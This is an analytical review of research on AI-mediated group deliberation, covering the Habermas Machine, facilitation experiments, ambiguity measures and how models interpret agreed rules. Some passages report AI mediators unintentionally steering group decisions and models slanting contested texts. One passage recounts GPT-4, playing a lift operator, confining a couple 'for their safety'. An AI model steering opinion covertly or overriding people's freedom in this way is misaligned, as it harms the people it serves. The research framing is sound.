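Several critics think that consensus is the wrong goal for deliberation. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions what kind of agreement an artificial "generator of consensus" brings about, and whether it is morally inclusive. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's case as a dispute over Habermas. On this reading, Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion and never said that people should organise a discussion around reaching it.

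Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, agrees and explains the difference. People who are open to agreement try to convince others and may be convinced themselves, while people who aren't open to it just try to get their way. People need this openness to argue properly, but they can argue properly and still disagree. Users of the Habermas Machine never argue with one another. The machine takes their preferences as given and maximises them, whereas deliberation should let people consider what their preferences ought to be. Palomo Hernández also argues that the design doesn't let the process end with the discovery that the positions are irreconcilable.

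The complaint about fixed preferences seems overstated, since members read statements based on other people's opinions, criticised them, and sometimes changed their own position. The last objection matters more for convergence. Yudkowsky wanted an extrapolation of people's wishes to fail visibly if those wishes were too chaotic, but the Habermas Machine returns a winning statement for every group, however divided. Members can still rate that statement poorly, and it can report their division, so a failure would be detectable. But someone who reads only the winning text might miss it.

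BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* objects that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not trust, empathy or respect between group members. Without those measurements, we can't tell whether people came to understand their opponents or whether the machine produced wording that created "the illusion of consensus". The post also argues that people often discover the values behind a disagreement through friction with each other.

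In their 2026 discussion, Tessler and colleagues from the DeepMind team accept part of this. They write that people who work separately have little chance to build trust, and that it is still unclear whether an agreement needs such trust to last. They also point to surveys after the sessions, in which participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. These answers are reassuring about pressure, but people can learn what others think without coming to respect them.

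The team itself raises further problems. In large groups, maximising endorsement might lead to short, bland statements. The reward model may wrongly predict the preferences of people who struggle to express their views or who don't write standard English. Participants who work out how the system behaves could misstate their opinions to pull the statement their way. The team suggests showing people the machine's predictions about them as one remedy. In the high street example, Agnes could then have corrected a wrong ranking before it decided the vote.

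One proposal would divide a group of 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for the whole group. Residents could check the statements at each level, which they couldn't do if a model processed all 1,000 opinions at once. However, the machine would select statements for endorsement at all three levels, and an exception that matters to two people at one table could disappear at the first. Those two might still endorse their table's statement without noticing the loss, as people often did in the experiments on reworded opinions.

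Zaghouani would require every group statement to include a line that names the value conflicts the group has not resolved. Participants could also see which contributions lay behind each phrase and challenge any phrase that misrepresented them. Nobody has yet tested this design on a real group. In the high street example, the line might read, "We have not agreed how much trade the town should give up for safety." If Tom, Priya and Agnes could truthfully delete that line when they met again after the trial, that would be better evidence of convergence than a higher rating for the statement.

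## Whether opinions move together after mediation

People can endorse a group statement without changing their minds. In the Habermas Machine experiments, Tessler and colleagues measured people's own positions by asking how far they agreed with a short claim on each issue, such as "Taxes are too high". After the session, opinions within groups were on average slightly less divided. It is harder to tell whether different groups moved toward the same position.

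### The group agreement index

The researchers summarised each group's division in an index they call group agreement. They take the share of members who agree with the claim, subtract the share who disagree, and drop the sign:

group agreement = |share who agree − share who disagree|.

If three of five members agree and two disagree, the index is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. An even split scores 0 and a unanimous group scores 100. Neutral members count towards group size, so a three-to-one split with one neutral member scores 40.

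The index records only which side people are on, so someone who goes from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" doesn't affect it. It also doesn't show which side has the majority. A group that goes from four in favour and one against to one in favour and four against still scores 60, although at least three of its members have switched sides.

In the three main experiments, the index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so a rise of 8 points equals about one extra switch in every five discussions. More people than that probably switched, since switches in opposite directions cancel out. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first of these experiments and by similar amounts in the other two.

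Tessler and colleagues also had 372 people rate one another's written opinions without seeing any group statements, and this group's index didn't change. People's answers can converge merely because they answer twice, so a study without a control group might wrongly credit discussion with the change. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2022 event in 32 countries on how to govern virtual worlds. A control group of 6,101 people answered the same survey twice, without any briefing or discussion, and the spread of their answers shrank on 69 of 71 questions. Among the 6,342 people who discussed the issues, it shrank on only 43 questions and grew on 28.

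Answering twice therefore can't easily explain the rise in the Habermas Machine experiments. But the 372 people in the comparison group also wrote no criticisms and had no joint proposal to respond to, so they may have thought less about the issue. In a closer comparison, people would criticise statements that the machine had written for a different group on the same question.

Participants' reports suggest that their opinions moved modestly. They said that their view had not changed in 60.3% of rounds, and that it had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. The 60.3% and 66.6% must overlap, so in at least a quarter of rounds, participants said that their view was unchanged but that the group statement expressed it better than their own text had. Some of the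 support for the group statement therefore reflected a preference for its wording rather than a change of view, much like that of the British writers who preferred a model's paragraph to the one they had written.

### Movement towards the majority

About 77% of the discussions in the main experiments began with some disagreement. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, more often than the smaller side, which grew in 20% to 26%.

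When people move towards their own group's majority, agreement can rise in every group while the population stays as divided as before. Suppose a town is evenly split on lowering the voting age, and researchers form two groups of five. One has three people in favour and two against, and the other has two in favour and three against. In each group, one person joins the majority. The index rises from 20 to 60 in both groups, but five of the ten are still in favour.

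The arithmetic shows where the disagreement went. If *p* is the share in favour in each group and *P* is the share in the whole population, then for groups of equal size

*P*(1 − *P*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + average of (*p* − *P*)².

The left side is the total disagreement. On the right, the first average is the disagreement within groups and the second is the disagreement between them. Before the discussion, the town's total disagreement is 0.25, with 0.24 within groups and 0.01 between them. Afterwards the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 is within groups and 0.09 is between them, so people now agree more with their own group and less with the other one.

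Most of the Habermas Machine experiments can't show how much of this happened, because different groups usually discussed different questions. In the virtual citizens' assembly, all the groups considered the same nine questions.

### The citizens' assembly

The assembly's members deliberated without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that members' opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five questions.

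| Claim | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| The UK should try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| The UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| The UK should encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| The UK should raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| The UK should reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum but weaker for the other three issues. On Brexit, opinions didn't move. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

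Chance is unlikely to explain all five shifts, since nine tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce only about one false result in every two assemblies. The shifts also don't follow a single party's programme, as the same people became more supportive of both admitting asylum seekers and encouraging national pride. This is the best evidence in the Habermas Machine work that separate groups might end up with similar views.

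But people can move in the same direction without coming closer together. On asylum, support in the assembly rose from a minority to roughly half, so unless many members were neutral, the assembly was more evenly divided after the discussions than before. The assembly also had no comparison group that considered the nine questions without the machine, and every group had the same mediator. If that mediator was biased toward one side, it could have moved all the groups that way.

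### The test for machine bias

Tessler and colleagues tested whether slanted statements from the machine were moving people's opinions. They again used embeddings to place texts on a line from disagreement to agreement, then calculated, for each group and question, the share of the machine's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If the slant had an effect, groups that saw more of these statements should have moved further towards agreeing. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship. In the main experiments, they had tested movement towards the majority in the same way and had also found no significant relationship.

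These results make it unlikely that people simply followed whichever side most of the statements took, but they are weaker evidence against a slight influence. In the assembly, the estimated slope was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data fit anything from no effect to a slope of about 0.25.

The test also relies on the slant varying between discussions. If the machine leaned equally far towards agreement in every discussion, the test would find nothing, even if the lean had moved everybody. The average slant on each question would be a more direct check for a constant lean. The test would also miss a machine that kept its statements in the middle but gave one side better arguments. Readers who didn't know the study's purpose could judge the arguments.

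An AI mediator could realistically have a constant lean in one direction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that language models from several popular families systematically push texts on contested topics in particular directions when they draft or improve them. In the paper's simulations, a social network could amplify these biases and shift collective opinion. The models and task differed from those in the Habermas Machine experiments, so the result doesn't show that the Habermas Machine was biased.

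### Dividing money between charities

Another Google DeepMind team found that an AI can change what groups decide without changing how much their members agree. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget between three of the charities, discussed the split by text for five minutes, and then privately split the budget again.

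One study, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on three different models. The other, with 675 people, compared having no facilitator with having one of two versions of Google's Gemini. The first version mainly summarised the discussion, while the second version asked questions when it detected problems, such as people agreeing before anyone had given a reason.

Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but there was little room for an increase because the median consensus score was already 91 out of 100 after the first discussion. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. The transcripts don't support that impression, since members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before and people wrote slightly fewer messages.

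The facilitators affected where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in groups with the questioning facilitator than in groups without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. The larger shift is about a sixth of the roughly 33% each charity would get in an equal split. The analysis was exploratory, but chance would rarely produce two differences this clear among nine charities and two facilitators.

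Nobody had instructed the facilitators to disfavour this charity. Parisi and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the facilitators often repeated and formalised members' unusual proposals. If someone suggests 10% for a charity without much thought, and the facilitator writes "So far we have a proposal of 10%", that number becomes a starting point for everyone else. The group then appears to agree as much as it would have without the facilitator, but on a different figure.

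### Why the two results need not conflict

The charity experiments and the Habermas Machine experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect convergence.

| | Habermas Machine | Charity experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Task | State a position on a public policy | Divide a budget among three charities |
| Contact between members | None, only written opinions sent to the machine | Live text chat |
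| What the AI does | Writes statements for members to rank and criticise | Adds summaries or questions to the chat |
| Time | About 15 minutes per question | Five minutes of discussion per round |
| Reward for agreeing | None for ordinary members | More say over the real donations |
| Comparison group | People who rated one another's opinions | People who chatted without an AI |

The comparison groups probably matter most. People who only rate opinions can't make or answer an offer. In the charity experiments, groups without a facilitator could bargain and had a reason to, so they reached agreement by themselves. Both results would follow if people move closer in opinion once they have a joint proposal to respond to, whether from a machine or from one another.

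In Tessler and colleagues' data, members' views converged to a similar extent when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that mediation itself may cause the convergence. However, these were only the rounds in which the human mediator had done well, and the groups may have converged by similar amounts but on different positions.

### Tasks with a correct answer

When a task has a correct answer, researchers can check whether a group found it as well as whether the group agreed. Psychologists often use hidden-profile tasks, in which each member has part of the information and the group can identify the best option only by pooling it.

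Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Some groups had an AI facilitator that hadn't been given the answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Among groups without the facilitator, 32.6% unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 56.5% of groups with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

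*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from 281 groups choosing a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the decisions. The two studies used different models and timed their messages differently, but they also differed in what members knew at the start. Córdova and colleagues gave each member information that favoured a different candidate, so members had a disagreement to resolve. In Alsobay and colleagues' task, every member's information favoured the same wrong city, so groups could easily agree on the wrong choice.

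If researchers scored that task with the group agreement index, a unanimous vote for the wrong city would get 100. On asylum policy, nobody has a known correct answer that would reveal such a mistake. Some moral disagreements depend on facts, and the better decisions about job candidates show that an AI can help people pool facts, but those decisions don't show that an AI can lead people to wiser values.

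### Other trials on contested policies

In trials on political questions, different kinds of help have sometimes led to similar changes of opinion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed one of three policies in groups of three. Beforehand, some talked for seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and assumptions without arguing for a side. Others wrote down their thoughts or watched an unrelated video. No AI took part in the discussions.

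During the discussion, the gap between a group's most extreme members narrowed in all three conditions, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. The researchers tested whether each figure differed from zero but report no test of whether the figures differed from each other, so the larger drop after the chatbot is only suggestive.

The direction of change is more relevant to convergence. Whichever preparation they had, participants moved on average about a third of a point towards opposing both live facial recognition by police and work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Their average view on ending federal funding for public broadcasting hardly changed. The chatbot mainly led people to change their ratings earlier. Before the discussion began, 30.1% of those who used it had changed their rating, compared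 with 17.4% of those who watched the video, but by the end the groups had moved about equally far.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Finnish trial in which organisers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on a platform with automated moderation. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, with a somewhat different set-up, mostly supported this finding.

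These results support the idea that opinions move in a common direction, since the direction stayed the same when the preparation changed in America and when the moderator changed in Finland. But the moderators had little opportunity to steer participants. In this format they keep order without giving opinions or seeking consensus, and the automated version manages a speaking queue and displays arguments that the organisers have vetted. Participants also normally read the same briefing, which could itself point them in one direction. The Habermas Machine has far more influence over the content than these moderators do, because it writes the text that everyone has to judge.

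A conversation with an AI can shift people's opinions in the same direction without bringing them closer together. For *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed policy proposals one-to-one with one of six language models. Their opinions tended to shift in the same directions as those of people who had taken part in organised public deliberations. Those earlier deliberations had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but *DeliberationBench* found no evidence that the AI conversations did.

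Discussion can also improve without people changing their positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model suggested more considerate wording to people in partisan conversations. Mutual understanding improved, but participants' policy attitudes didn't shift. The paper also reviews work which found that a chatbot that only asked people to explain their own arguments made extreme positions less common, though that could be no more than a move towards the middle.

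Goyal and colleagues separate a general pull towards the average from individual changes of mind by checking whether the order of opinions changes. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the average, the person most in favour before the discussion is still most in favour afterwards. The order changes when arguments persuade some people enough to move them past others. On 69 of the 71 questions, it changed more among people who had discussed the issues than in the control group. Discussion evidently did more than pull opinions together, and it often left them further apart. Anyone could run the same calculation on the published Habermas Machine ratings.

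### An experiment with several mediators

If different mediators lead similar groups to different opinions, agreement within one group is not evidence that other groups would reach the same view. The charity experiments show that this can happen in a five-minute chat with money at stake. The Finnish trial suggests that it needn't happen when moderators don't comment on the substance of the discussion. None of these trials compared different mediators that write the group's position to see whether their groups ended up on the same side.

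Such an experiment would recruit people from one population, randomly assign them to groups, and randomly assign each group a mediator. The mediators would be the Habermas Machine, an AI built on another company's model, a trained human, and two copies of the Habermas Machine with hidden instructions to favour opposite sides. The researchers would reveal these instructions afterwards. All groups would consider the same questions without a shared briefing, and a control group would answer the survey twice with no mediation in between. The agreement index might rise under every mediator, so the researchers would compare the groups' final positions.

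| Explanation | Groups with the same mediator | Groups with different mediators |
|---|---|---|
| People share a destination | End up alike, whichever side began as the majority | End up alike |
| Groups drift towards their own majority | End up on different sides, depending on how they began | Differ no more than groups with the same mediator |
| Mediators steer | End up alike | End up apart |

The copies with hidden instructions would show whether the experiment could detect steering. If even their groups reached the same position as the rest, steering would be an unlikely explanation for the agreement among groups with the other mediators.

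The experiment would have to be large, whereas the assembly had 200 people and one mediator. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% support for a policy under one mediator and 50% under another, researchers would need nearly 400 people per mediator if they compared only the final answers. They would need more because group members influence one another, but fewer if they took each person's starting position into account.

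A second session could mix participants whose first groups had settled on opposite sides into new groups of five, each with a mediator its members hadn't had before. If nearly all the new groups settled on the same side, including those that began with a majority against it, the case that mediation leads people to a common view would be much stronger. If each group instead settled on the side that three of its five members started on, the first session's agreement would have depended mostly on who was in the group.

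## Whether agreement on wording survives concrete cases

People often suspect that agreed statements win support because the wording is vague enough for everyone to read in their own way. Legislators sometimes rely on this. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that when a law has several possible meanings, each drafter can assume the one they prefer and will be more willing to pass it. Vague wording could do well in the experiments too, since rules that nobody minds tend to get good Polis scores and an AI mediator has to please a whole group. If vagueness explains the agreement, the agreement should break down once people apply the words to particular cases.

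Wording can leave a case undecided in two ways. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call a term ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings and vague if it has one meaning without a clear boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because no particular height makes someone tall. A rule against harmful replies has both problems, since even people who take it to mean emotional harm can disagree about whether a blunt answer causes it. The experiments below don't separate the two, and "ambiguity" mostly refers to both.

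### Sharing a principle or sharing a verdict

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) explains how people who disagree about basic values manage to live under the same laws. They reach what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which nobody works out all the steps from a general theory to a verdict.

In some of these agreements, people share a principle but disagree about how it applies to particular cases. They agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or they favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Somebody else often has to settle the cases later. For example, American legislators could create large regulatory agencies because they agreed that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and left the agencies to decide what those words meant.

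In others, people share a verdict but differ on the reasons. One person wants to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another because ecosystems depend on them, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. All three can support the same law. Sunstein thinks courts largely work this way and should. Judges have many cases to decide quickly, and they show one another respect by leaving deep commitments alone when they can decide a case without them. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein says that people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. The moral-graph team moved in the opposite direction, from how ChatGPT should answer the girl considering an abortion to what it should take into account.

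People can agree on a rule's wording, or on how to apply it, without holding the same values. If they endorse a rule but apply it differently, they may have agreed on little more than the words, unless they disagree only about the facts. If they apply it the same way, they may still have different reasons, as Tom and Priya did when they accepted a three-month trial of closing the high street. Concrete cases can therefore provide evidence against shared values more easily than they can establish them.

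### Scoring disagreement over cases

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a measure called DELTA. They take a statement and a set of cases, and ask many raters whether the statement permits each case. If *x* is the average verdict on a case, from 0 for no to 1 for yes, the disagreement on that case is

*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*).

The DELTA score is the average of *d* over all the cases.

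Suppose ten people judge the statement "The street should be safe and good for trade." Five think it permits closing the street on Saturdays and five think it doesn't, so *x* is 0.5 and *d* is 1, the maximum. Nine think it permits a lower speed limit, so *x* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.36. A single dissenter raises *d* this much because *d* is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random will conflict, divided by the highest that chance can be. Here the chance is 18% and the highest possible is 50%. Averaged over these two cases, the statement scores 0.68.

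Raters also say whether the statement prohibits each case, because a statement may do neither. Someone who answers no to both questions counts as 0.5. If all ten people did that, *d* would again be 1, even though they all agreed that the statement didn't cover the case. A high score can therefore mean either that people read the statement in opposite ways or that it doesn't cover the case. The researchers can split the score into these two parts, but their main results use the total.

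Asking people about dozens of cases for hundreds of statements would be very expensive, so the team mostly used simulated raters. GPT-5 invented the cases and wrote short descriptions of 30 people with opposing interests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, then answered as each person.

To check the simulation, the team wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a version of the legal test for incitement to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." Three hundred Americans, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, each applied two of the policies to 20 real campus controversies. The simulated raters' scores ranked the policies in a moderately similar order to the human scores, with a correlation of 0.48. With only 20 policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8. A model's direct ratings of how ambiguous each policy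 was matched the human scores less well, as did counts of abstract words.

The researchers told the human raters to act like referees and set their own views aside, but told the model to answer from each invented person's "own point of view". Some of the simulated disagreement may therefore be about politics rather than the wording.

In a second check, the researchers wrote 20 statements about Australia becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but were meant to produce the same verdicts from everyone, and ten sounded precise but depended on a disputed term. DELTA separated the two kinds perfectly, while models asked to rate the statements directly ranked them in nearly the reverse order. The researchers had described the simulated raters as people who read the disputed terms differently, so the setup partly ensured DELTA's success. Still, the examples show that a rule can sound vague and settle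 the cases that come up, so we can't judge the public constitution's principles only by how vague or precise they sound.

### Whether vaguer statements win more support

Dong and colleagues expected more ambiguous statements to win broader support. They tested this on four public Polis conversations, one about regulating Uber, held in Taiwan in 2015, and three from Austria's 2022 climate assembly. Polis had divided the voters in each conversation into two groups, and the researchers measured a statement's breadth of support by its approval rate in the less favourable group. They compared this rate with the DELTA score of each of the 413 statements that had enough votes from each group.

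More ambiguous statements did not reliably win broader support in any of the four conversations. In the Austrian discussion of energy, they tended to win less support, with correlations of about −0.14 to −0.30 for most reasonable choices of which statements to include.

The team also scored 612 winning statements from the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly for ambiguity, covering eight of its nine questions. In the 203 discussions that began with members on both sides, fewer members strongly agreed with more ambiguous statements and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. Vague wording seems to have weakened support without reducing opposition.

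This is evidence against the simplest form of the suspicion, but the measurement is rough. All the raters were simulated, and nobody compared them with real people on these topics. The model used English translations of the Polis statements. Its prompts didn't specify a country for the raters, and one of those who judged the British assembly's statements on prisons was a homeowner in Michigan.

Errors like these tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose the true correlation between ambiguity and broad support were 0.3, and the simulated scores tracked human ones as well as they did for campus speech. The expected correlation in the data would then be only about 0.3 × 0.48, or 0.14. This could easily have gone undetected in even the largest conversation in the analysis, which had 133 statements and so a margin of error of 0.17 either way. It would probably have shown up in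 the four conversations together. A moderate advantage for vague statements therefore looks unlikely, provided the simulation worked as well on Uber and energy as on campus speech, but a small one remains possible.

The comparison also doesn't show how much support a typical statement would keep once people saw a list of cases. DELTA scores are meaningful only relative to other statements judged on the same cases by the same raters. If every statement in a conversation were equally vague, there would be no correlation, even if vagueness had raised support for all of them. The assembly's statements had also all won a ranking within their group, so the most unpopular wordings, vague or precise, were already gone.

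Neither a Polis vote nor a percentage that combines slight and strong agreement shows a loss of strong agreement. A precise rule that people care about and a vague one they don't mind can both get 85% agreement. Publishing the share who strongly agree would help readers tell them apart.

### Leaving the cases to a model

When developers train a model on a list of agreed rules, the model decides how they apply. A paper by He and colleagues describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. When GPT-4 was told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, it shut a couple in the lift to keep them safe. Most people who endorse Asimov's first law would probably object to applying it this way.

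He and colleagues tested how often models disagree about such rules. They reworded 56 principles from an earlier constitution for Claude and had five openly available models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. With five judges, that would happen if each independently departed from the usual answer only 13% of the time. But for a rule about recognising universal equality and another about wanting only humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented in more than 85% of conversations, which would require each judge to depart from the usual answer nearly a third of the time.

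The researchers borrowed two remedies from law. Courts have conventions for reading statutes, such as keeping to the literal text or following the law's purpose. When the team told all five models to use the same convention, they usually disagreed less, though how much this helped depended on the rule.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. A model proposed new versions of five of them, and the researchers selected the versions that one judge applied most consistently under 12 different reading conventions. Disagreement about a rule on torture and cruelty fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale where 1 is an even split. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change of meaning. But the original rule required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new one requires it to "not promote or condone" torture. A cake recipe clearly obeys the new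 rule, but readers could disagree about whether it obeys the old one. The judge's verdicts probably became more consistent partly because the new rule requires less. Members of the public who wanted a chatbot to speak out against cruelty might prefer the original, even though it was applied less consistently.

A list of principles may not determine a decision, even when each principle is clear. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models write principles to explain people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. The researchers then applied each list to new pairs in two ways. In one, a model read the whole list and picked a reply. In the other, a model judged which reply each principle favoured, and the reply favoured by more principles won. The two methods picked the same reply 73% of the time, where chance would give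 50%.

The 73% shows that more than a quarter of the decisions depended on how the principles were combined, which a plain list doesn't specify. It therefore doesn't measure how often two people, or two different models, agree about what a constitution means. Huang and colleagues left their model to settle conflicts between the public's principles, so the same problem could arise with their list, though nobody has measured it.

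Clifford and colleagues also tested whether different models interpret a principle the same way. When two models both classified a principle as applicable, they gave the same answer about which reply it favoured 72% of the time. But a single model asked twice gave the same answer only about 81% of the time, so that inconsistency could account for most of the disagreement between models. Rewriting weak principles using examples raised agreement between the two ways of combining principles from 73% to 78%, but did little to raise agreement between models.

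All the judges in both sets of experiments were models, so the results don't show how people who had voted for a rule would apply it. They do show that a rule people voted for can leave a lot open to the model's interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that models settle disputed terms without the debate that would normally surround them. When a regulator decides what "reasonable" means, people can read its reasons and appeal. But if a chatbot interprets "harmful" to include hurt feelings, the people who voted for the rule may never find out.

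### Values cards that fit every scenario

Values cards should be less prone to this problem because they list what a person attends to. Klingefjord and colleagues want values to be specific enough that "the idea of being shared isn't vacuous". But in their test that mixed cards from different scenarios, participants were about as likely to choose a card from another scenario (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). Either the values generalise, as the researchers conclude, or the cards are too general to reflect the differences between scenarios.

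The paper itself argues that people develop special values for special situations, such as parenthood or medicine. If the cards captured those values, some of the parenting cards should have seemed less wise for a girl considering an abortion, and the two percentages should have differed.

The way the software chose the cards may have hidden such a difference. It started with the 12 newest cards and the 12 that participants had picked most often per showing, then displayed the six closest to the participant's own card. If it counted picks from all three scenarios, a card that suited only abortion would have dropped in the ranking whenever participants in another scenario passed over it, while a more general card would have stayed near the top. A model writes the cards, and the researchers mention that they can adjust how specific the cards are, so how well a card applies to other scenarios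 is partly a design decision.

The researchers' reading has some support. Participants passed over more than 60% of the cards, so they weren't accepting everything. A value can also apply to many subjects and still rule out many answers. Under the "Epistemic Humility" card, claims should be no stronger than the evidence, which rules out an overconfident answer about homework as much as one about abortion. But the card also needs to distinguish between two replies to the same question, and the 38% figures don't show whether it can.

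Researchers could test this with people who endorse the same card but disagree about abortion. They would show each person pairs of actual replies to the girl and ask which reply follows the card better. Some replies are better by almost any standard, so a second group would choose between the same pairs without seeing the card. If 85% of the first group and 80% of the second picked the same reply, the card would have added little. If only 55% of the second group picked it, the card would have produced much of the first group's agreement.

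Participants in the first group would then say which reply they wanted ChatGPT to send. Pro-life and pro-choice participants might agree about which reply followed the card, but the pro-life participants might want ChatGPT to send the other one. In that case, both sides would have understood the card the same way, but they would not both want ChatGPT to follow it.

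## Whether the agreement holds in other countries and at other times

Everyone in the moral-graph trial lived in the United States and voted only once. Convergence is a claim about people in general, so if it is true, voters in Lagos or Jakarta should make much the same judgements, and voters everywhere should still make them a month later. No team appears to have asked people outside the United States which values are wiser. But researchers have asked people in many countries what a wise person is like and how AI should behave, and others have asked the same people to make the same moral choices several times.

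### What people in different countries call wise

Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, studied how people recognise wisdom in others. The paper lists samples from eleven countries, not the twelve in its title. About 2,700 participants imagined ten people each facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. The ten included a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a 12-year-old, a 75-year-old and the participant. Each participant compared one of the ten with the others on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring about other people's feelings, then rated how wise all ten were.

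In all eight regions the characteristics fell into the same two groups, although the researchers had expected cultures to differ. The first, which they call reflective orientation, includes thinking before acting, looking at an issue in many ways, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, includes caring about others' feelings, considering their point of view and recognising that one might be wrong.

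In every region, participants gave higher wisdom ratings to people they saw as reflective. Seeing someone as caring and aware of others affected the ratings less. Participants thought the scientist and the teacher were about equally reflective and the teacher was more aware of others, but they rated the scientist wiser. Only people who seemed both very reflective and very aware of others got the highest ratings.

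Participants compared people in pairs, so a habit of agreeing could not easily have produced this pattern. The samples also varied in religiosity, since 80% of the Moroccans but only 22% of the North Americans called religion quite or very important in their lives. But the researchers recruited whoever was convenient, which in the Americas meant university students. They also acknowledge that using a standard questionnaire may have made the answers more alike.

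People can agree on what a wise person is like and still disagree about which value is wiser. Most of the characteristics describe how someone reaches a decision and give little indication of what the decision should protect. Two brothers might both call their grandmother wise because she stays calm, thinks things over and remembers how earlier quarrels ended, yet disagree about whether she was right to tell their cousin to stay in an unhappy marriage.

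If people everywhere associate reflection with wisdom, an international moral graph could be misleading. The narrator of a transition story typically reflects on an experience and draws a lesson from it, so readers in Peru and India might say that the narrator had become wiser whichever value the story ended with. Researchers who took the procedure abroad would therefore need stories there, too, that go in both directions between two values.

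### Consultations on how AI should behave

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. A third lived in the United States and the rest in countries such as Mexico, Kenya, India and Japan, but all could read English. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 requests, on subjects where people with different values might prefer different replies. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec.

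On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed most on replies involving fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty, and disagreed more often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures how often a person agreed with a model, and people may have agreed with one another less. Suppose two participants choose between pairs of replies, and each agrees with the model on 80% of them. If they depart from the model independently, they will make the same choice in

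0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of cases. If they never depart from it on the same pair, the figure falls to 60%. OpenAI published agreement for each section of the Model Spec but did not break it down by country, so we can't tell whether Kenyans and Americans departed from it in the same places.

OpenAI also points out that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. The model may have matched participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like. The company could check this by having the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence about the rules.

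Participants also rated criteria for a good reply and could write their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published these criteria, including those that conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to explain the Islamic context. Both had positive average ratings.

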